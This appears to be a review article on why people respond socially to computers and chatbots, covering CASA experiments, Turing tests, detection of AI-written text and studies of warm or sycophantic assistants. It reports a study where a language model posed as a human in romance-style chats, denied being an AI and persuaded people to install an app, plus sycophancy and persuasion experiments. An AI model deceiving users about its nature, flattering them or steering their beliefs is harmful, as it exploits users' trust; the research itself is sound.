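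Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They trusted the model more than the human partner overall (p = 0.007), and the difference was clear for emotional trust (p = 0.004) but not for reliability (p = 0.076). When the model asked them to install an app, 46% did, compared with 18% when the human partner asked.

About ten of the 22 participants complied with the model and about four with the human. In an exact test, this difference is statistically significant only if everyone who complied with the human also complied with the model. The human recommended a puzzle game and the model a productivity tool, so some participants may have found the model's app more useful. Agreeing to try a free app is also very different from handing over savings.

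The result for trust is stronger, but its cause is unclear. The researchers think the model did well partly because it came across as a caring listener, and one participant reported feeling "heard and understood". But participants also had much more contact with the model than with the human partner, sending it 70% to 80% of their messages. The staff were chatting as part of their normal job and may have put in less effort than a scammer with a quota. A real scammer would also have had months of practice, as the researchers acknowledge. The experiment shows that a model can outdo briefly trained amateurs at gaining trust over a week, which is worrying, but not that models are better at it than professional criminals.

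One participant briefly suspected that a partner was an AI because his answers were so "nice and caring", but believed his denial. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been a program, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. They may have been reinterpreting oddities they had excused at the time.

Automatic filters also had trouble with this kind of fraud. The researchers ran three widely used filters on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, covering only the stages before any request for money. Meta's filter flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams, which rely on urgency and threats. Because the romance-baiting messages were friendly and supportive, it flagged only 2% of those conversations, all for mistaken reasons.

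## Why do people respond socially to computers?

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's words into questions. If someone typed that she was unhappy, the program might ask why she was unhappy. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

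The participants who trusted a language model in the experiment by Gressel and colleagues thought they were texting a person, but Weizenbaum's secretary knew she was typing to a machine. There are two main explanations for why people like her respond socially to a machine. They may follow social habits without thinking about what they are dealing with, or they may, at some level, believe the machine has a mind.

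### Replacing a person with a computer

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University began to study people's social responses to computers in experiments. The Noisy Channel's *slouching toward creepiness* (2010) quotes Nass on the method, which was to take a finding about how people treat other people and change "other people" to "a computer". The team then ran the experiment with a computer in place of one of the people to see whether the finding held. This research programme is called "computers are social actors", or CASA. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) claimed that everyone responds socially to computers, whatever their age or experience.

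The best-known experiment, from 1994, is about politeness. Pupils give kinder answers about a lesson when their teacher asks them what they thought of it than when a colleague of hers does. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes how the Stanford team tested whether people are polite to a computer in the same way. A computer showed students 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test and told all of them that they had got 8 answers right. It also displayed praise for its own teaching. The students then rated the session on 21 items, including how friendly, warm and helpful it had been. The ten who gave their ratings on the same computer averaged 5.6 on a combined index, while another ten who used an identical computer in the next room averaged 4.5. The program used no name, face or voice and never said "I", so the students were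 apparently being polite to a machine with hardly any human features.

The students might have been polite to whoever wrote the program rather than to the computer. Sundar and Nass (2000) tested this possibility in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*. This explanation fits the politeness result poorly, though, because a student who wanted to spare the programmer's feelings had the same reason to do so on either computer.

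In a second experiment, reported in *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) had 56 students rank 12 objects, such as a torch, a compass and a mirror, by how useful they would be for surviving in a desert. Each student then exchanged views with a computer and made a final ranking. The program derived its ranking from the student's initial ranking, for example by moving the object in second place to fifth, so the two rankings differed to the same extent for every student. The researchers told half of the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that only their own work would count.

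Students who shared an evaluation with the computer felt more like part of a team and moved their rankings closer to the computer's. They also found its information friendlier, although the text was identical for everyone. Merely calling the student and the computer the "blue team" had no effect. Fiske and her colleagues describe how people who have to cooperate also come to like each other. But a student whose evaluation depends on the computer has a practical reason to listen to it, even without feeling like part of a team. That wouldn't explain why the information seemed friendlier, though this was the weakest of the effects.

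In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested flattery on 41 people who worked on a task with a computer. Some received praise they believed was sincere, some received neutral feedback, and some received praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, and so equally likely after good and bad work (a likelihood ratio of 1). Even so, the last group felt better than those who got neutral feedback, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more. They responded much like the people who believed the praise was sincere, but with about 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

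The team found similar results for several other social rules:

- People gave more help to a computer that had helped them than to a different one, and there was some evidence that they retaliated against an unhelpful one, as Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, report.
- Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, gave computers a dominant or submissive style using only a few cues. They report that their 48 participants responded to these styles as they would to similar people.
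- Participants rated a computer with a female voice as more expert on love and relationships, and one with a male voice as more knowledgeable about computers.

Most of these samples were small, and small experiments that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate effect sizes. The gap in the politeness experiment was about one and a half standard deviations, which is suspiciously large for something as subtle as politeness to a desktop computer.

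### Habit or belief?

In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) review the experiments and explain the results as *mindless* responding. Through years of practice, people learn social scripts, which are sequences of behaviour for situations such as buying a coffee or receiving a compliment. A few cues are enough to start a script, and people follow it without checking whether it suits the situation. Someone who thanks a cashier every day may thank the self-service checkout before noticing that it is a machine.

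Reeves and Nass also give an evolutionary reason. Until recently anything that talked was a person, so the human brain has had no time to evolve a separate automatic response to talking machines. This claim is stronger than the explanation from practice, because an evolved response should be much the same in 2026 as it was in 1994, while people can lose a learned habit within a few years.

Nass and Moon reject the alternative explanation that people anthropomorphise computers. They define anthropomorphism as a thoughtful, sincere belief that an object has human characteristics, and their participants denied holding such a belief.

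Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo define anthropomorphism more broadly in *On Seeing Human* (2007), as attributing human characteristics, intentions or emotions to things that aren't human. In their account, people know more about human minds than about most machines, so they draw on that knowledge when they lack a better explanation. People anthropomorphize more when they are lonely, because a humanlike thing offers some company, and when they need to understand or predict what something will do. For example, a driver may be more likely to say that her car "hates the cold" if it often fails to start.

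The two accounts lead to different predictions:

| Change in the situation | If people follow scripts mindlessly | If people attribute a mind |
|---|---|---|
| The computer has a more human voice or face | Little difference, once there are enough cues to start the script | Stronger social response |
| The user is distracted | Stronger response | Weaker response, if attributing a mind takes thought |
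| The user is lonely | No clear difference | Stronger response |
| The system is hard to predict | No clear difference | Stronger response |

Experiments have produced evidence against each of the first two explanations. Lee (2010), in *The more humanlike, the better?*, had people play a trivia game with a computer that either flattered them or gave neutral feedback. Flattery was no more effective with a recorded human voice than with a synthetic one, which counts against the idea that people were attributing a mind to the computer. But Xu, Chen and Huang (2022), in *Deep mind in social responses to technologies*, report that in Lee's work, people whose attention was under more strain became more suspicious of the computer's feedback. This counts against mindlessness, which predicts that they would accept the feedback more readily. People who tend to think less analytically did show stronger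 social responses, but thinking style is only a rough guide to how much thought someone gave to a particular game.

The participants' denials don't settle the question either. Few people would tell a researcher that they had worried about a computer's feelings. Kim and Sundar (2012), in *Anthropomorphism of computers*, also question whether anthropomorphism has to be a conscious belief. Their participants denied treating an interactive website as human, yet attributed personal qualities to it. If people can attribute a mind automatically, as Epley and his co-authors also allow, then both accounts are compatible with denial and with the result of distracting someone. The last two tests in the table would then be better. For instance, an experimenter could vary how predictable the same program is and see whether that changes how polite users are to it.

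Xu and colleagues analysed responses from 834 people and drew statistical maps of how trustworthy different technologies seem and how much using them feels like dealing with a social being. They conclude that mindlessness explains the responses better. Their method usefully avoids asking people outright whether they think a machine is human, but the researchers have to infer how people were thinking rather indirectly, from the pattern of their ratings.

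Other experiments keep the partner's behaviour the same and change only whether people believe it is human. In an experiment by Schechtman, participants had a text conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies. Those who thought they were talking to a person in the next room did much more to establish a relationship than those who knew it was a program. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found that people made more social displays towards the same interviewer when it was labelled "human" than when it was labelled "computer". Fridlund regards smiles as tools for influencing others, and on his view people have less use for a smile when nobody is there to see it.

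These results are compatible with the politeness experiment. That experiment compared one computer with another, so it could show that people treat a computer somewhat socially, but not that they treat it like a person. Perhaps habit produces a weak social response to almost anything that uses language, and believing that someone is there strengthens that response.

### Does the effect still exist?

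Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 participants in the Netherlands (average age 23). She followed the original scripts but left out a group that had filled in the ratings on paper. The average rating was 5.7 whether participants answered on the same computer or the other one. Her sample was large enough to rule out an effect anywhere near as large as the original, but not a difference of up to about a third of a standard deviation.

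She suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. The students of the early 1990s used computers every day, but mainly for email and word processing, and a computer that commented on their work would have surprised them. She points to other social responses that wear off. In a three-week study she cites, people found a chatbot less likeable and felt less intimacy with it after each conversation. If she is right, the evolutionary explanation is wrong, since it implies thirty years should make no difference.

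Heyselaar also mentions a problem with her experiment. People now tend to assume that computers share data through the cloud, so her participants may have thought that the first computer would have access to what they typed on the second, and been polite on both. The averages are consistent with this, since both of her groups scored 5.7, close to the polite group in 1994 (5.6) and well above the franker one (4.5). But Dutch students in 2022 may have liked the lesson more than Californian students did in 1994, so comparing the two studies provides only weak evidence.

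*Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, a preprint, reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect, while older adults do, particularly those aged 43 to 51. The older group is roughly the generation of the original Stanford students. The age difference makes the cloud a less likely explanation, unless older people think about it less. The preprint attributes the difference to familiarity, but people of 50 have used computers for more years than people of 20 have. Familiarity could explain the difference only if it meant having grown up with talking devices, and comparing age groups at one point in time can't separate that from the effects of age itself.

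In *Building a Stronger CASA*, Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) proposed an explanation that would cover Heyselaar's result, three years before she published it. They agree that people often respond to machines mindlessly, but argue that people now have scripts for machines as well as for people. For example, someone may interrupt a voice assistant without thinking, though she would never do that to a guest. Heyselaar's students may likewise have had a script for rating software, learned from years of giving apps one to five stars, that does not include politeness.

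On this account, experience changes social responses but doesn't necessarily weaken them. Gambino and colleagues cite one study in which children responded less socially to robots over time, and another in which people came to trust a smartphone assistant over two months of use. But the theory can accommodate almost any result, because researchers can attribute politeness toward a machine to a human script and a lack of politeness to a machine script. To make predictions, they would have to find out beforehand which scripts people have for which machines, and Gambino and colleagues call this the first step.

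### Language-model chatbots

A chatbot built on a language model holds a conversation, remembers what the user said earlier and often sounds friendly, so people may well respond to it socially even if they no longer respond that way to a desktop computer. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* gives the novelty of chatbots and their richer social cues as reasons to expect this. If novelty matters more, the response should already be fading among people who have used ChatGPT since it appeared in 2022, but it should last if the cues matter more.

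Some research examines whether users pick up a chatbot's way of talking, as people do with each other in conversation. *Who Accommodates Whom?* separates words that manage the relationship between the speakers from the structural vocabulary of the task. Convergence on relationship words suggests a social response, while convergence on task vocabulary may only reflect the topic or a belief that the machine needs simple language. The paper reports that interpersonal language gradually converged, with both sides adapting. This favours a social response, although people can also pick up phrases from a novel without responding to it socially.

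Flattery also still affects people. In experiments by Cheng (2025), people discussed a real conflict from their past with a sycophantic model, one that tends to agree with users and validate them. Afterwards they were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Fogg and Nass similarly found that praise from a computer improved people's opinion of their own performance. But a reader might feel just as vindicated by an advice column that took her side. To show that the response is social, an experiment would have to compare the effects of the same agreeable text presented as conversation and as a plain document.

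People seem to act less considerately towards machines than towards other people. *One size fits all?* describes a robot version of a task that measures whether people leave others a choice when picking an object for themselves. Participants were less considerate towards robots than people are towards one another, even after the researchers adjusted the objects and the setting. The paper also cites a prisoner's dilemma study in which people cooperated less with robots than with humans.

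The most direct test for chatbots would be to repeat the politeness experiment, with some users rating the chatbot inside the conversation and others rating it elsewhere. Heyselaar's difficulty with the cloud would be greater with chatbots, because users know that a chatbot runs on a company's servers and may suspect that the company sees both sets of ratings. Paper forms would avoid this, but people may be blunter on paper than on a screen.

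## What can people infer about a writer from text alone?

In a chat window, people can't see the writer's face or hear their voice, and they can't tell whether a pause means the writer is hesitating or has stepped away. They can still draw on the wording, spelling and punctuation, the length of the messages and the choice of what to mention. Until recently, they could also assume that a person had written the messages.

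### How readers use cues

Suppose a woman has a room to let, and a man she has never met emails to ask about it. She wants to know whether he would be a considerate lodger. In his email he thanks her for the advertisement, asks what time would suit her for a visit, and misspells two words.

In the mid-twentieth century the psychologist Egon Brunswik described this kind of judgment with the *lens model*. The woman can't observe the man's considerateness directly, so she judges it through the cues in his email, as if through a lens. A cue's *validity* is how closely it is related to the hidden quality, and its *utilisation* is how strongly it affects the reader's judgment. If considerate people ask about her time more often than others do, the question is a valid cue. If spelling has nothing to do with considerateness but his spelling mistakes make her think he is less considerate, she is using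 an invalid cue.

Later researchers turned the model into an equation. If readers pick up nothing beyond the listed cues, then

accuracy = match × predictability × consistency

Accuracy is the correlation between readers' judgments and the real quality. Match is how closely readers' weights for the cues follow the best ones, predictability is how well the best combination of cues predicts the quality, and consistency is how steadily readers apply their own weights. Multiplying invented values of 0.9 for match, 0.4 for predictability and 0.8 for consistency gives an accuracy of 0.29. Even a reader with perfect match and consistency would reach only 0.4, because the cues limit accuracy. People can therefore judge badly because they use the wrong cues or because the right ones are weak.

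### Personality in a short story

Küfner, Back and colleagues (2010) applied the lens model to creative writing in *Tell me a story and I will tell you who you are!* They had 79 people write short stories containing five given words. Observers read the stories and rated the writers' general knowledge and Big Five traits, the five broad personality traits that psychologists use most often. The observers tended to agree with each other but were accurate about only some of the qualities. OnFiction (2010), a bulletin on the psychology of fiction, lists the traits they failed to judge accurately.

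| Quality | Roughly what it covers | Did readers judge it accurately? |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Curiosity, imagination | Yes |
| Agreeableness | Kindness, cooperation | Yes |
| General knowledge | Knowing facts | Yes |
| Extraversion | Being outgoing | No |
| Conscientiousness | Being careful and organised | No |
| Negative emotionality | Being prone to worry and sadness | No |

A second sample of 126 writers gave the same results. Where readers were accurate, they had used valid cues correctly. For instance, they judged writers' verbal ability by how sophisticated the writing was.

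Agreeableness is the Big Five trait closest to warmth, so this result is encouraging for anyone hoping to recognise kind people from their writing. The accuracy may still be modest, because with 79 writers a correlation of only about 0.22 passes the usual significance test. If the correlation were that low, about 57% of the writers whom readers placed in the more agreeable half would belong there, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. A reader who thought 70% of writers were kind could then be 76% confident that a writer who seemed agreeable was kind. The failures in the table are also less certain than they appear, since samples of this size would usually miss a correlation of 0.15.

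Readers judged writers' kindness more accurately than how outgoing they were, whereas observers who see people's expressions and gestures judge sociability and extraversion best. A quiet person can write a lively story. The writers had little reason to make themselves seem kind, but someone who wants a room has good reason to.

### Lies and misread tone

Someone who is generally kind can still mean harm in a particular message, and they usually lie about it. *Are computers effective lie detectors?*, a meta-analysis by Hauch and colleagues, combined 44 studies that used software to look for linguistic cues in true and false accounts. Compared with people telling the truth, liars showed more signs of mental strain, expressed more negative emotion and distanced themselves more from events. They also referred less often to thinking and to what they had seen, heard or felt. Contrary to the researchers'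 prediction, liars didn't sound less certain.

The overall effect was small. For example, liars used about 0.24 standard deviations fewer words. Trusting only the longer half of such accounts would give a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, no better than the one for trustworthy faces. Some cues are also hard for a reader to use. Truth-tellers use words such as "but", "except" and "without" slightly more often, a difference that a program can measure but a person would hardly notice. These results come from accounts that can be true or false, so they may not apply to a message that is merely friendly.

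Readers can also mistake the tone of an honest message. In one of five experiments in *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005), people judged whether messages were sarcastic or sincere. According to the student newspaper Chicago Maroon, they were right about 75% of the time when they heard the message but only 50% when they read it, which is no better than guessing. They didn't realise how often they were wrong.

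Writers were overconfident too. The researchers' explanation is that a writer "hears" the intended tone while typing and finds it hard to imagine reading the words without it. In another of their experiments, described by the British Psychological Society, people who had just watched a performance of a comedian's joke overestimated how funny it would seem in an email. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) argue in *The closeness-communication bias* that closeness to someone can also lead people to overestimate how well they communicate with that person.

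If a prospective lodger emails a landlady "Fine, Tuesday then", she can't tell whether he is cheerful or annoyed. To seem warm, he has to write something warm, such as that he is looking forward to meeting her. But writers choose almost every sign of warmth in an email, so an inconsiderate lodger could write the same thing.

### Why text can feel closer than a meeting

Some theories of online communication imply that text should make people seem colder. Fulwood (2020) groups these as "cues filtered out" theories, because they assume people need nonverbal signals to understand each other's feelings and form good impressions. But in 1996 the communication researcher Joseph Walther proposed the *hyperpersonal model* to explain how people who only write to each other can come to feel closer than they would if they met.

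AURA Lab's *Hyperpersonal Model* describes four processes that work together. To illustrate them, suppose the lodger and the woman exchange emails for a month before he moves in.

- He shows her his best side, mentioning that he cooks but not that he leaves the pans.
- She has little information about him, so she fills the gaps with favourable guesses.
- Neither has to reply at once. He can delete an irritable sentence and answer after a night's sleep.
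- Her friendly replies encourage him to be friendlier still, which seems to confirm her guesses.

*Language, Psychology, and New New Media* (Walther and Whitty, 2020) reviews the hyperpersonal model after 25 years. Romance fraudsters can exploit the processes it describes for months, but those processes don't require dishonesty. A lodger, for example, may mean every word of his emails and still be less patient in person than he was in writing.

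The hyperpersonal model's weak point is its assumption that readers guess favourably. Kruger's readers also had to guess the tone of a message, and they often got it wrong. A neutral email may well seem hostile to someone expecting a complaint and kind to someone hoping for a friend. The model therefore explains how text can produce unusual closeness, but it doesn't imply that it usually will.

In the lens model, careful editing makes the cues in emails less valid because it makes the emails of considerate and inconsiderate people more alike. A reader who guesses favourably about the writer becomes more confident without having any more evidence.

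### Telling people from programs

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) tested whether people could tell if a person or a language model had written a text. Their 4,600 participants read self-descriptions for job applications, dating profiles and home rentals, some from real websites and some from GPT-2 or GPT-3, language models now several generations old. In the main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time. Neither payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback noticeably improved their accuracy.

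The participants weren't simply guessing, because they agreed with each other slightly more than chance would explain. When they gave reasons, some said that warm and genuine language was a sign of a human writer. The researchers then compared the cues that affected participants' judgments with the cues that really separated the texts:

| Feature of the text | Participants took it as a sign of | It was really a sign of |
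|---|---|---|
| Repetition | A program | A program |
| Nonsense | A program | A program |
| Conversational words | A person | A person |
| Grammatical problems | A program | A person |
| Long words | A program | A person |
| Contractions such as "I'm" | A person | A program |
| "I" and "my" | A person | Neither |
| Words about family | A person | Neither |

Participants also gave too little weight to repetition, the best cue. The odds that a program had written a text were 47% higher if it was repetitive, but the odds that participants thought so were only 8% higher. Their shared mistakes made them easy to exploit. When the researchers used software to select generated texts that people would probably think were human, participants judged 66% of them to be human, compared with 52% of the texts that people had written.

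Those readers couldn't ask questions, but the interrogator in a *Turing test* can. The interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a program at the same time and has to decide which is the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 of these games with students and online workers, each lasting up to five minutes. They later added 396 games of fifteen minutes. Some of the language models received only brief instructions to seem human, while others received a *persona*, a description of a character to imitate. The character was an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

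| Program | Instructions | Game | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Brief | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Brief | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA (1960s) | None needed | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Brief | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
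| ELIZA (1960s) | None needed | 15 minutes | 17% |

A figure of 50% means interrogators couldn't tell the program from the person. GPT-4.5 did better than the people it competed against, though nobody had told those people to play a character. The same model failed with the brief instructions. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen's view that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so.

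The interrogators mostly made small talk or asked about opinions, feelings and experiences. They often based their verdicts on the style of the messages. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, probably because the models had learned from so much writing about human life. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a trick such as telling the program to ignore its previous instructions. Few did this, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway. People who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at spotting the models.

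Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a similar test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail, because less Finnish text is available for training and everyday Finnish differs considerably from the formal written language. Of the 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the person, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. If the undecided judges are left out, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 69%, so the sample is too small to rule out some real ability to tell the two apart.

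In 23 exchanges, the judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. They were right in only 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. Language had been the most accurate way to catch the impostor in earlier experiments of this kind, where people pretended to belong to a group, but it misled these judges when the impostor was a language model.

By 2026, constant friendliness may also have come to suggest a chatbot, whereas Jakesch's participants had associated a warm tone with people. Some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators took ELIZA for the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from AI. The Finnish researchers let the model write its own instructions for passing as human, and these included avoiding "continual friendly validation". None of these experiments directly tested whether people's interpretation of friendliness had changed.

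### When a program supplies the cues

A cue is valid when it regularly goes with some quality in the writer. If considerate people tend to ask what would suit the reader, that pattern will recur in human writing, and a language model trained on that writing can learn it and produce the question for anyone who wants a considerate-sounding email. Stronger and more common patterns are generally easier to learn, so the cues that helped readers most are often the easiest to generate.

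Models may have more trouble with experiences that only a few people know well. Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 Turing test among rock climbers in which a language model was fluent in climbing slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Flaws such as repetition and nonsense can also reveal that a program wrote the text, but developers have good reason to remove them.

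Suppose that the woman with the spare room thinks 70% of applicants are considerate, and that 80% of considerate applicants and 40% of inconsiderate ones would write a warm email unaided. Suppose also that 95% of the emails that applicants get from a chatbot are warm, whoever asks for them. The value of a warm email then depends on who uses the chatbot:

| Considerate applicants using a chatbot | Inconsiderate applicants using one | Likelihood ratio of a warm email | Chance that its sender is considerate |
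|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.0 | 82% |
| Half | Half | 1.3 | 75% |
| All | All | 1.0 | 70% |
| One in five | All | 0.87 | 67% |

In the last row, a warm email counts slightly against the applicant, because inconsiderate people are more likely to have had help writing it. But even if she could spot every generated email, she would learn only who had used a chatbot, and an honest applicant who is unsure of his English has good reason to use one. She would probably learn more by calling an applicant's last landlord.

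## Do people trust and follow warm chatbots more?

People who consult a chatbot usually know it is a program, whereas the woman with a room to let may not know that a program wrote an applicant's email. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether last night's rice is still safe to eat, and it cheerfully compliments his question and tells him it is. The cheerfulness could affect him in four ways. He may see the chatbot as more human, say that he trusts it, become more confident that the rice is safe, and eat the rice. Eating it is *reliance*, which means acting on a system's answer. Experiments that vary a chatbot's warmth get different results for these four outcomes, so it helps to consider them separately.

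### Do people see machines as warm or cold?

In *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) report nine studies in which people thought about AI in social terms. The systems ranged from smart vacuum cleaners to programs that play chess or recommend videos. People saw a system as warmer if its interests aligned with human ones, and as more competent if it worked without human oversight. The finding about warmth fits the stereotype content model, in which people see groups that compete with their own as cold, and it means that a machine's perceived warmth depends on more than its manner.

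Two later studies looked specifically at chatbots and language models. *The silicon service spectrum* found that people perceive chatbots mainly in terms of warmth and competence, and that moderately competent chatbots seemed warmest. It used multidimensional scaling, which is usually based on how similar people find things. Using this method partly answers Koch's objection that people use these two dimensions because researchers give them the scales. In *Humans Perceive Warmth and Competence in Large Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that people rated language models as more competent than other humans and about as warm.

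### Seeming human and being trusted

For *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) recruited 115 people with an average age of 21, many of them through a university, and told them they would be talking to an AI. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and competence. Each of the 58 tried all nine combinations on a single topic (biology, US history, healthy living or relationships) and rated each combination from 1 to 7 after two exchanges. The table shows how much the ratings changed from the minimal level.

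| Rating | Medium warmth | Maximal warmth | Medium competence | Maximal competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | +1.02 | +1.31 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Closeness | +0.60 | +0.76 | +0.51 | +0.41 |
| Trust | +0.54 | +0.60 | +1.97 | +2.31 |
| Usefulness | +0.67 | +0.53 | +2.56 | +3.02 |
| Frustration | −0.67 | −0.74 | −1.95 | −2.16 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, while competence did not. Competence affected trust almost four times as much as warmth did. Participants noticed both changes about equally, with ratings of the chatbot's warmth rising by 2.83 points between the minimal and maximal levels and ratings of its competence rising by 2.97, so the gap isn't explained by the warm versions being too mild. The small effect of warmth on trust may come partly from perceived competence, because participants also rated the warmest version 0.40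 points more competent than the coldest.

Trust in the chatbot rose between minimal and medium warmth but hardly changed between medium and maximal warmth (p = 0.918).

The other 57 participants talked to versions that differed in empathy. Some seemed to share the user's feelings and others seemed to understand them. Seeming to share feelings raised ratings of the chatbot's warmth by up to 1.31 points but had no significant effect on trust. Seeming to understand them raised trust by about half a point. It also made the chatbot seem more competent, which may be why trust rose.

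In their discussion, Kadambi and colleagues say that a friendly but incompetent chatbot seemed less human. Their analysis doesn't support this, since the effect of warmth on human-likeness did not depend significantly on competence (p = 0.154).

### Agreeing with a warm chatbot's mistakes

Trust ratings don't show whether people act on a chatbot's answers. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, cites earlier research in which people relied more on AI that they perceived as warm. But relying on a chatbot may also lead people to see it as warm. An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to a warm or a neutral chatbot.

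In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 adults six multiple-choice questions. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. One question asked which animals other than primates were the first to show that they recognised themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but some participants saw the chatbot suggest Asian elephants. One group had a neutral chatbot. The other had the same answers rewritten with emojis and emotional words, beginning with "Amazing question!" and ending with an offer to explore the topic together. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

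When the chatbot was wrong, participants' odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high if it was warm rather than neutral (p = 0.030). At that rate, someone who would accept half of a neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about 67% of a warm one's. The 95% confidence interval for that figure is 52% to 80%, so the true effect could be very small or very large.

Warmth raised the odds of agreement almost as much when the chatbot was right (by a factor of about 1.9, p = 0.057) as when it was wrong, which is the case the researchers stress. The two estimates are too close to show that warmth has a different effect when the chatbot is wrong. A simpler explanation is that warmth made people slightly more willing to agree in general, although the effect across all six questions also fell short of significance (p = 0.077).

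Surprisingly, warmth did not make people significantly less accurate, even on the questions that the chatbot got wrong. Each question had four options, so some of the people who accepted the warm chatbot's wrong answers might otherwise have picked another wrong option.

Warmth didn't detectably change how often people checked the answers either. Checking seemed to depend on the person, as 82 participants consulted ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. When the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its warmth, and four of those counted it against the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth influences people without their noticing. That is possible, but people can also notice a tone and not think it worth mentioning.

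The result about wrong answers needs replication. It is one of many effects the researchers tested, and its p-value is 0.030, so it could be a fluke. Their model also adjusts for ratings that participants gave after seeing the chatbot's answers, such as how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot. If warmth changed those ratings, the adjustment could make the effect of warmth look larger or smaller than it was.

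### Changing people's minds about a flood barrier

People can also lose confidence in one source because another has argued against it, which may have little to do with warmth. One earlier study found that people who saw a fundraising chatbot as warmer donated more to charity, but this may be because generous people see more warmth in everyone.

In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang gave 407 adults in the UK a scenario about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

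All the assistants used the same arguments, but the warm ones added greetings, praise and emojis. Half of the warm assistants and half of the neutral ones tailored their explanations to the participant's job, studies or hobbies, so a gardener might have read about flood barriers in terms of drainage.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
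|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 60% (41 of 68) |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% (39 of 72) |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 58% (42 of 73) |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% (44 of 78) |

Without tailoring, warmth made the assistant less persuasive. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, the warm version lowered confidence in the experts by 7.7 points less than the neutral one did (p = 0.022). With tailoring, the warm version lowered it by 4.0 points more, but this difference was not significant. Averaged across the tailored and untailored conditions, warmth made little difference.

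The researchers suggest several reasons but tested none of them. Praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, and emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. References to someone's hobbies may have seemed odd from an assistant with a neutral tone. But the finding that the plain assistant persuaded most depends heavily on one group of 102 people, and the warm, tailored assistant did not do significantly worse.

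Warmth had no visible effect on decisions. Across the tailored and untailored versions, 57.1% of initial approvers who talked to a neutral assistant later rejected the budget, compared with 57.0% of those who talked to a warm one. With this many people, the true difference could still be up to about 11 percentage points in either direction. It is also unclear how much of the switching the AI caused, because the assistant always spoke last and no group read the same arguments without it.

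The experiment is also a fairly direct test of the warmth heuristic. Participants rated whether the assistant was honest, unbiased and a source of integrity. The researchers call this "competent trust", but the questions are mostly about morality. Participants clearly noticed the friendly manner, since they rated the warm assistants 5.41 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral ones 4.49. But they did not seem to infer good character from a few compliments and emojis. Warmth changed their ratings of the assistant's honesty and integrity by only −0.07 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.33 to 0.19.

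Thinking an assistant is honest may still make people more likely to follow its advice. Participants who rated it higher on honesty and integrity were more likely to do so, but they gave these ratings after deciding and may have wanted to justify their choice.

### A likeable financial adviser

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, found that people can trust an adviser more even when its advice is worse. They had 64 people play investors with particular needs, such as steady dividend income, and discuss possible shares with a language model. Some compared an extroverted adviser with a conscientious one. They preferred the extroverted adviser, were more satisfied with it and reported more emotional trust in it, although their final rankings of the shares matched an expert's less closely after using it.

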